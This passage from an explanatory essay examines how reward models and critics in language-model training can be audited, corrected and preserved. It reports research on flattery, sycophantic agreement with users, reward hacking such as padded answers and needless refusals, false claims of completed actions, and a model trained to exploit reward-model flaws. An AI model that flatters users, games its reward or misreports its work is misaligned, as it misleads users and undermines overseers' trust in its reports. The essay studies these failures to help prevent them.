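Sodhi and colleagues compared two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ChatGPT's users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. According to its rubric, the first favoured a confident tone and concrete output, "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. It also tended to accept the user's assumptions and penalise caution. The second penalised invented details and false claims to have done things such as sending an email. The two groups had seen different prompts and answers, so their preferences may explain only part of the difference. In another test, the method showed that a reward model for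 web pages gave more weight to appearance than function. It had preferred a page with broken buttons because the layout was better.

The researchers warn that training against the first reward model could amplify flattery like that of the GPT-4o update, but they didn't train a policy to check. They also say it is unclear whether removing a criterion from a rubric and training against the edited version would remove the behaviour from the policy.

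A rubric also only approximates the reward model. For the first reward model, the judge's agreement on new comparisons reached about 76%. Rubrics are especially likely to miss narrow habits. If creature words decided one comparison in a hundred, a criterion about them could improve agreement by at most one percentage point, and the search might never find it. OpenAI's goblin audit worked because someone already suspected particular words.

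### Which biases a simple correction can remove

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for specific biases, then tried to remove the biases without retraining. Four of the models were recent and strong, and the fifth was an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

| Bias | What the tests found | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
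| Length | The older model favoured wordy answers, and several newer ones penalised them | Bias shrank |
| Dislike of hedging | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an expression of doubt | Bias shrank in all five models |
| Position | The place of an answer in a list shifted choices by 2% to 28% | Bias shrank in three models |
| Agreement with the user | Models endorsed a user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time | No clean improvement |
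| Writing style of particular language models | Weak correlations with reward, about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 | Too entangled with content for a simple fix |

The agreement figures include only questions that the reward model had answered correctly before the user suggested an answer. One of the strong recent models still endorsed the user's wrong answer to these questions 58% of the time.

To correct a bias, the researchers collect the network's last-layer activations for answers with and without a feature such as hedging. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then remove the part of each activation h that lies along p:

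$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the scalar head has weights w, the score changes from w·h to

$$w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p).$$

The correction removes that direction's contribution to the score. This works well if the direction represents little besides the bias. The direction for agreement with the user also seems to carry information about whether the user is right, and the correction could not reduce harmful agreement without drawbacks such as less agreement with users who were right.

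Average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, with all the corrections combined. Fein and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, and correcting for length improved the picks for four of the five models. They did not examine whether policies learn these biases in reinforcement learning.

### A harmful reward model with a good benchmark score

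Developers usually judge a reward model by its benchmark score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used benchmark with 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

Puri and Prakash's reward models, trained on 1,000 harmful pairs, show how much such a score can miss. After training on medical pairs alone, their Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 86.0% of pairs from seven other fields, such as law, relationships and home safety, up from 0% before training. After training on financial pairs instead, the figure was 97.3%.

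The reward model's RewardBench 2 score fell from 83.8% to 78.5% after the medical training and to 79.0% after the financial training. Someone might notice the drop by comparing it with the original, but anyone who simply downloaded the harmful model from a public site would see a score slightly above that of a reputable related model based on Qwen, which scored 77.9%.

One reason is that RewardBench 2's safety questions test a different kind of harm from the training pairs. The pairs contained plausible but dangerous advice, such as not rushing a toddler to a doctor after a first seizure. The benchmark tests whether a reward model favours the right response to harmful requests, and the altered models' accuracy on those questions fell by only 6.6 and 11.0 points. The harmful preference also weakened on open-ended questions, where the models chose the harmful answer 16.9% and 36.9% of the time.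 The preference extended beyond medicine and finance, but it was not a general preference for harm.

The benchmark also records only which answer scores highest, not by how much. In the original model, sound advice scored 37 points higher than harmful advice on average, whereas in the altered models harmful advice scored about 3 points higher. Puri and Prakash traced this change in scores to the activation at the last token, which the scalar head reads. In the original model, activations for sound advice formed an average angle of 77.9° with the head's weights, and those for harmful advice 92.8°. An angle below 90° gives a positive score. Harmful training first brought the two averages close together and then swapped their order, leaving them just over one degree apart.

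Training the same model on 1,000 pairs that favoured politeness also narrowed the gap between the average scores for sound and harmful advice, but sound advice still scored higher on average. The model scored harmful advice higher in 9.5% of pairs. Narrow training of any kind may therefore weaken a reward model's preference for sound advice, while only harmful data reverses it.

Puri and Prakash did not train a policy against these reward models, and they say the danger to policies remains inferred. It is plausible because, in a 2026 study they cite by Jørgenvåg and colleagues, rewards from a language-model grader made open models broadly misaligned after a short warm-up. The reversed gap is small, but that would not necessarily protect a policy, since GRPO divides each group's scores by their spread, which can magnify small differences. However, if a policy never gives dangerous advice,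 the reward model has no such advice to reinforce. The warm-up in the Jørgenvåg study was meant to overcome this cold-start problem.

### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Benchmark scores predict how well a reward model performs in some uses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding and other areas. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

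Benchmark scores were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. The researchers took a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests and trained it using PPO with each of 17 reward models. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, with averages close to the 60.3 of a similar policy trained with DPO.

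Some top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for strong reinforcement learning. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than simply download the model. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest score on the original RewardBench produced the weakest policy.

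Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ enough among the answers the policy actually writes. They measure this with the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives all the likely ones almost the same score, the policy has little to learn from. The time needed for a given improvement provably grows at least in proportion to the variance of these scores raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

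They tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, treating a strong reward model's scores as the true reward. Five of the reward models they used to train the policy had learned from different mixes of answers. Another ranked every answer correctly but gave them all similar scores. The table shows how well each property predicted the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts.

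| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from elsewhere | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy hurts, because the researchers tested only a handful of reward models and deliberately included the accurate model with low variance. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on, since policies trained with less accurate reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

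Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models and found that the best reward model differed between policies. One of the four had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward.

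An auditor who knows nothing about the policy will therefore struggle to predict how much it will improve. Predicting particular habits is even harder, and these experiments didn't test this. They measured average quality, which can be high even when the policy has also learned to flatter people.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

An audit that finds a bias in the reward model gives developers a chance to fix it before they train the policy. If the reward model overrates long answers, they can subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy may then exploit some other bias instead. They call this reward bias substitution and show why an auditor can miss it.

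Suppose the features of an answer, such as its length, confidence and accuracy, are normally distributed under the reference policy, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The optimal policy with a KL penalty then shifts the average of each feature by an amount that depends on how the features vary together. If the developers remove a weight g on length, the average of any feature φ changes by

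$$\Delta_\phi = -\frac{g}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\phi,\ \text{length}).$$

The covariance is measured over the reference policy's answers. Suppose g/β = 1 and every feature is measured in standard deviations. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.4, the correction raises the policy's confidence by 0.4 standard deviations. If the correlation is zero, confidence stays the same. Accuracy follows the same rule, so it falls if the reference policy's longer answers tend to be more accurate and rises if they tend to be less accurate.

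Nothing in this formula depends on the set of answers that the auditor uses. Two developers could make the same correction to the same reward model, get identical audit results, and end up with very different policies because they started from different ones. Lamparth and colleagues use a setting of this kind to prove a general result. They construct four reference policies for which every score on a fixed audit set is the same, even if the auditor knows the true quality of each answer in it. The correction has a different result for each policy:

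- True quality improves and no other bias changes.
- True quality improves, but another bias changes too.
- Another bias changes and true quality doesn't improve.
- True quality falls, although no other bias changes.

The researchers also produced the problem in real training. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the Skywork reward model in which Wang and colleagues had found the extra spaces. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

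| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test with open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked.

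Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at the level of the starting model, so the penalty caused the changes. Confidence rose only slightly while accuracy fell a great deal, and the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. The shorter answers may have left the model less room to recall facts before answering, so part of the drop in accuracy could be overcorrection.

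Lamparth and colleagues also retested a correction for length by Huang and colleagues on five reward models. Across all answers to all prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But when a reward model picks the best of several answers, it compares answers to the *same* prompt. In those comparisons on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the four strongest models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this new bias was larger than the original. With one reward model, the chosen answers to school mathematics problems became 3.6 points less accurate. The correction by Fein and colleagues did better, improving results for four of the five models.

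The researchers propose auditing a corrected reward model by examining the answers it leads a policy to produce. Developers would use the original and corrected reward models to pick the best of several answers, or in short reinforcement learning runs, and compare the results. They would measure at least correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, and try two or more starting policies from different model families. The researchers prove that such measurements can distinguish the four outcomes. None of the 30 published works on correcting biases that they surveyed reported enough to do this. Twelve showed that the policy improved, but not whether other biases changed.

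The proof assumes that developers can measure true quality and have a complete list of the biases that matter. In practice, the audit can only rule out substitution among the features on the list. OpenAI could have measured length, confidence and sycophancy without noticing the mentions of goblins. A short run may also end before overoptimization begins.

### Is testing the final model enough?

If the best way to audit a reward model is to look at a policy's answers, developers might as well skip the audit and test the final policy. Users interact only with the policy, so an error in the reward model can't hurt them unless the policy learned it. Testing the policy can also catch problems that came from elsewhere, such as a critic or fine-tuning data.

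The evidence supports much of this argument, but no study described here listed a reward model's biases, predicted which ones a policy would learn, and then trained the policy to check the prediction. Until someone does, a reward model audit is a poor reason to trust a policy if it finds no biases, or to reject one if it finds many. Tests of the policy itself should count for more than the audit in deciding whether to release it.

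But testers find mainly what they look for. None of the tests that OpenAI required before releasing the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy. If a rubric had shown that the reward model favoured confident agreement with the user, OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to add such a test. ARGO wasn't public at the time, and nobody can say whether it would have found the problem, but a reward-model audit can suggest behaviours to test for even if its predictions are unreliable. Outputs alone can also be hard to interpret. In the study where Anthropic trained a model to exploit reward-model flaws, the only team that failed to find the model's objective was the one limited to sending it prompts.

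Auditors can also examine rare behaviour much more easily in a reward model than in a policy. If a policy gives a dangerous answer once in a million times, testers need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. With a reward model, an auditor can write the answer and score it immediately. A high score means that further training would encourage the answer whenever it appeared, though the policy may never give it more often.

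Finally, tests of a policy apply only to that policy, but developers may train several policies with the same reward model. ChatGPT's answers showed that it mentioned goblins too often, but not that a reward favoured the word and could lead the next model to overuse it too.

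## Should labs keep these networks?

A lab can trace a policy's habit to a reward model only if it still has the model, or at least a record of its scores. Storing the model's weights is inexpensive, but an investigator usually needs other things as well, some of which take up far more space.

### What a lab would have to store

To score new text with an old reward model, a lab needs the model's weights and the code that formats the prompt and answer. If the lab used a language model as a judge, it needs the judge's prompt, rubric, sampling settings and exact model version, because changing any of these can change the scores. A lab that uses another company's model as a judge can't store that model, and may lose access when the company retires it.

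A critic is harder to preserve in a useful form because it predicts the reward that one particular version of the policy will get. Suppose a stored critic gives a half-finished solution a 50% chance of success, but the released policy solves the problem from that point 80% of the time. The critic may have been wrong, or it may have been right about an earlier policy that succeeded half the time. To find out, an investigator has to load the policy checkpoint from the same point in training as the critic and have it finish the solution many times. An auxiliary head also needs its matching trunk, since it takes the trunk's activations as input.

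A network with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. The table compares that size with the rest of a hypothetical training run, in which a policy of the same size writes 4,096 answers per step for 2,000 steps. The answers average 4,000 tokens, and the lab saves a checkpoint every 50 steps.

| Item | Storage |
|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.14 TB |
| Starting checkpoint, also the reference policy | 0.14 TB |
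| 40 policy checkpoints | 5.6 TB |
| 40 matching critics | 5.6 TB |
| All outputs, with token probabilities and critic predictions | 0.26 TB |

Together these take up about 11.7 TB. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the reward model costs about $34 a year and storing the whole set costs about $2,800. Resuming training exactly from any checkpoint also requires the optimiser's state, which typically adds 12 bytes per parameter. Saving that state for all 40 pairs of policy and critic brings the total to about 79 TB and the cost to about $19,000 a year. The logs would also grow to 6.6 TB if the policy were an agent whose attempts averaged 100,000 tokens.

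The critic's predictions take up only about 0.07 TB of the logs in the table. An investigator could use these predictions, along with the rewards and the training settings, to recalculate every advantage the run used without loading any critic.

### What an investigator could do with them

Good logs may have been enough for the goblin investigation, since OpenAI describes comparing existing outputs. But the logs didn't show whether the word "goblin" itself raised the score. An investigator with the reward model could test this by replacing the word in an otherwise identical answer and scoring both versions.

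A lab could also retrain the policy with one signal changed, which is the most direct test for a lasting mark. For the GPT-4o update, a run without the thumbs-up signal could separate its effect from those of the other changes. The lab would need the starting checkpoint, the prompts, the training code and every other grader. It would also need several runs of each version, because two runs can differ by chance. This could be too expensive at full scale, but a few short runs from the same checkpoint might show whether sycophancy begins to increase.

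Outside reviewers could also use a stored reward model. They can write two answers that differ only in viewpoint and compare their scores, without having to find a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal its preference. In early 2024, Interconnects argued for access to these networks, partly for accountability. It reported only about ten known reward models that people could run on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and none came from the top laboratories.

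Researchers now have more open reward models to study, including the Skywork model that favours extra spaces. The largest companies mostly publish descriptions of theirs instead. OpenAI has published findings from rubrics that approximate two of its reward models, but it hasn't said what kind of grader rewarded the goblins, so an outside reviewer wouldn't know whether there was a network to ask for.

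### Using a critic after training

A critic can also help a policy while it writes. In *Don't Throw Away Your Value Model* (2023), Liu, Cohen and colleagues combined a PPO-trained policy with its critic in a tree search. The search explores several continuations, uses the critic to score the unfinished texts, and chooses the next token based on the results. On four tasks, this produced better text than the policy alone.

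A simpler method adjusts the probability of each candidate token a, given the text so far s:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{\hat V(s,a)/\beta}$$

Here V̂(s,a) is the critic's prediction after the token is added, and β sets how strongly the prediction counts. If two tokens are equally likely and the critic predicts 0.6 after one and 0.4 after the other, then with β = 0.1 the first token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if the critic overrates the second token by 0.3, predicting 0.7, that token's probability rises to 73%. Developers who use a critic this way are deploying it, so its errors affect every answer directly.

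Later work made it less important to keep the original critic. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues showed in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) that developers can train a scorer for unfinished text while the policy stays frozen, so a lab that wants a critic for its released policy can train a new one. The new critic wouldn't reproduce the old one's mistakes, which helps when generating text but makes it useless for investigating the original training run. Many labs also switched to GRPO, which leaves no critic to reuse.

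### Reasons to delete them

A competitor with a stolen reward model could learn what the lab rewards and train its own policies with it. Someone could also search the model for behaviour it overrates. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, so the thief would get most of that model too. A lab should therefore protect a reward model about as carefully as its unreleased language models. But it already has to protect those, and it can store an old reward model offline because nobody needs quick access to it. If a lab publishes both its reference policy and its final policy, outsiders can infer some of what it rewarded even without the reward model.

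Privacy is a harder problem. Preference records can contain users' conversations, and keeping them for years may conflict with privacy law or with what the lab has told its users. The lab could delete the conversations and keep the reward model, along with its scores on prompts written by staff. This would protect most of the personal data, although a network can memorise some of its training text. But the lab could then no longer check whether a bias came from the people who compared the answers.

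Cost is a weaker objection to storing these networks than to maintaining them. After five years, the software may no longer run, and nobody may remember which reward model trained which policy. A lab can reduce this risk by storing the software with the weights, along with a few hundred test answers and their known scores, so that it can later check whether the network still gives the same scores.

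Keeping these networks could also create false confidence if a lab finds little wrong with its reward model and presents that as evidence that the policy is safe. This is a good reason not to use an audit of the reward model as a safety test, but it isn't an objection to using a stored reward model to explain a known fault in the policy.

### Could a lab rebuild the reward model later?

If a lab could reconstruct a reward model from the policy trained on its rewards, the lab could safely delete the original. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a method for doing this, contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.

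For each prompt, the method takes one answer from the trained policy and four from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. A new network R then learns to pick out the trained policy's answer. It gives answer i the probability

$$P(i \text{ came from the trained policy}) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

If the network does this as well as possible, its score equals the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt. This ratio also defines a policy's implicit reward, but here the network learns it from sampled answers, without access to token probabilities.

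Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B policies with five known reward models, then compared a reconstruction of each reward model with the original. The scores from the reconstructed and original models had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89, and the models ranked 12% to 16% of answer pairs differently. The researchers also trained new policies with the reconstructed reward models. GPT-4 chose the new policies' answers over the original policies' answers just under half the time (46% to 49%).

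But in a comparison of training methods, training with the reconstructed reward reduced the KL divergence from the original policy only by about half, from 0.046 to 0.024. Two policies can give equally good answers overall and still differ in small habits, so the GPT-4 comparison doesn't show that a reconstruction would preserve a preference for goblins.

The researchers also tested whether the method could find reward hacking in three settings where they knew what to look for: overoptimization against a proxy, padded answers and excessive refusals. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the reconstructed score into features, then looked for those that contributed unusually heavily to known examples of hacking. The resulting score ranked a hacked answer above a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the proxy reward.

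They then trained the policy again with a penalty on those features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. In the overoptimization test, the gap between the proxy and true rewards shrank from 1.86 to 0.41. However, finding the features takes roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, and investigators would have to suspect a habit before they could collect examples of it.

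### Why many rewards fit the same policy

A policy's behaviour is never enough to recover its reward completely. As the implicit-reward derivation showed, a constant remains unknown for each prompt, and so does the overall scale unless the lab recorded β.

The reward is also ambiguous when features of the answers vary together. Suppose the trained policy's answers are always one unit longer and one unit more detailed than the reference policy's. A reward of 1 per unit of length and 0 per unit of detail explains the difference, but 0 for length and 1 for detail explains it equally well, as does 3 for length and −2 for detail. These rewards would train very different policies if length and detail varied separately.

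In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to measure this uncertainty. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of text features, estimate a probability distribution over the weights, and update that distribution as they see more pairs of answers. A wide distribution means many rewards still fit the pairs. They tested the method on models with up to about a billion parameters, trained to write less toxic text. Policies trained with the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as those trained with the true one.

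Their estimate can be overconfident because it treats the uncertainties in the weights as independent. In the example with length and detail, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. If each weight starts with a variance of 1, its true variance can't fall below 0.5 however many such pairs the auditor collects, but an approximation that ignores the link between the weights could report 0.01.

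Even an ideal reconstruction would show what the policy learned, which can differ from what the grader rewarded. In ByteDance's experiment, a badly initialised critic made the policy's answers shorter. A reconstruction from that policy might show a reward for short answers that no grader had given. It would also miss any reward model errors that the policy never learned, which could still affect the next policy trained with that reward model.

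The method doesn't save much space either, because the lab has to keep the reference policy, which is usually about as large as the reward model. If the lab has the original comparisons, it can train a new reward model, but reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds make partly different errors. Training a network to copy the logged scores would probably work better, at least for answers similar to those in the logs. Keeping the original reward model is more reliable than any of these methods and costs $34 a year.

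### What the law requires and companies promise

The main rules for advanced AI models in the EU, California and New York require developers to keep documents, but not the weights of reward models, critics or even released models.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to document general-purpose models. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, the Act defines these as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A network that only outputs a score hardly fits this definition. A language model that acts as a judge might, but developers only have to document a model once they put it on the market, so a judge used only inside a lab is probably exempt.

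The rules can still apply to a helper network through the documentation of the released model. Developers can meet their duties by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must document a model's training method, design choices and datasets, and keep the documentation for at least ten years. The Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on these models was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

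The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page. The chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. If a released model also served as a grader, this use belongs in the description. Signatories must also keep a detailed description of their safety measures, which could include a reward model that trained the policy to refuse dangerous requests.

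After a serious incident, signatories must report the factors that contributed to the model's outputs. A company that had deleted its reward model might be unable to say whether the reward contributed. That alone wouldn't break the rule, because signatories have to report this only "to the best of their knowledge". The chapter also allows deletion, since a company's duty to protect a model's weights ends once it has published or securely deleted them.

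California's law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and later reinforcement learning. A reward model built from such a model could pass that threshold. But the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) also requires a foundation model to be "designed for generality of output", and a reward model that produces only a score is not. A generative judge could qualify. Even then, the law's transparency rules would require the developer to keep only the information it had removed from published documents.

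New York nearly went further than California. Its legislature first passed New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which required developers to keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the requirement with a rule like California's. It also lets a new state office consider further reporting requirements, which could include more information about training.

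Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) makes the broadest promise to keep weights. It covers every publicly released model, and every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It doesn't mention reward models or critics, though a reward model that scores millions of answers could count as being in significant internal use. One of Anthropic's reasons is that researchers still have much to learn from past models, which applies equally to reward models. Anthropic calls preserving weights a "small and low-cost first step" and distinguishes it from keeping old models available to users, which costs much more. In January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

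| Rule or promise | What the developer must keep | How long | Are reward models and critics covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, transparency chapter | Documentation of the released model | 10 years | Only as part of its training method |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Descriptions of architecture, evaluations and safety measures | 10 years | Possibly, in the description of safety measures |
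| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Records of serious incidents | 5 years | Only if they contributed to the incident |
| California SB 53 | Information removed from published documents | 5 years | Not specifically |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Safety protocol and repeatable test records | Deployment plus 5 years | Not specifically |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended, from January 2027 | Information removed from published documents | 5 years | Not specifically |
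| Anthropic's commitment | Weights of released models and models in significant internal use | Life of the company | Not mentioned |

### How much is worth keeping

A lab could keep everything in the storage table, along with its data and code. It could keep only its reward models and a sample of scored outputs. Or it could keep full logs, rubrics and settings, but no weights except those of the released policy. Each choice would let an investigator answer different questions.

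| Question | Everything | Reward models and scored samples | Records without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did outputs with the habit score higher in training? | Yes | Only if the sample contains enough of them | Yes |
| Does the habit itself raise the score? | Yes | Yes | Roughly, using a copy trained on the logged scores |
| When did the habit begin to spread? | Yes | Roughly, if the samples are dated | Yes |
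| Did the critic's errors encourage it? | Yes | No | Partly, from the logged predictions |
| Would the policy lack the habit if the reward were different? | Yes, by retraining | Only by testing a similar model | No |

Samples of the logs are least useful for studying rare habits. If a word appears in one answer in 10,000, the full logs of the hypothetical run contain about 800 examples, while a sample of 10,000 answers contains about one. Logs alone can show that answers with the word scored higher, but not what would have happened under a different reward.

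A better option than any of the three is to keep the reward model, the starting checkpoint, the data, the code and the full logs, including the critic's predictions. The networks and logs take up about 0.54 TB in the example, less than 5% of the full set. With them, a lab could answer every question in the table except whether the critic's predictions were accurate for the policy at the time. To answer that question, it could also keep a few matched pairs of policy and critic from different points in training, at 0.28 TB per pair. The pairs are most worth keeping if the run used a λ below 1 or if the policy and critic shared a trunk, because the critic's errors can then bias the policy.

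The lab should keep these files for longer than the policy is in use. A reward can also influence later models, as with the goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, so it is sensible to consider deleting a reward model after the lab has retired the last model trained on outputs the reward model shaped.
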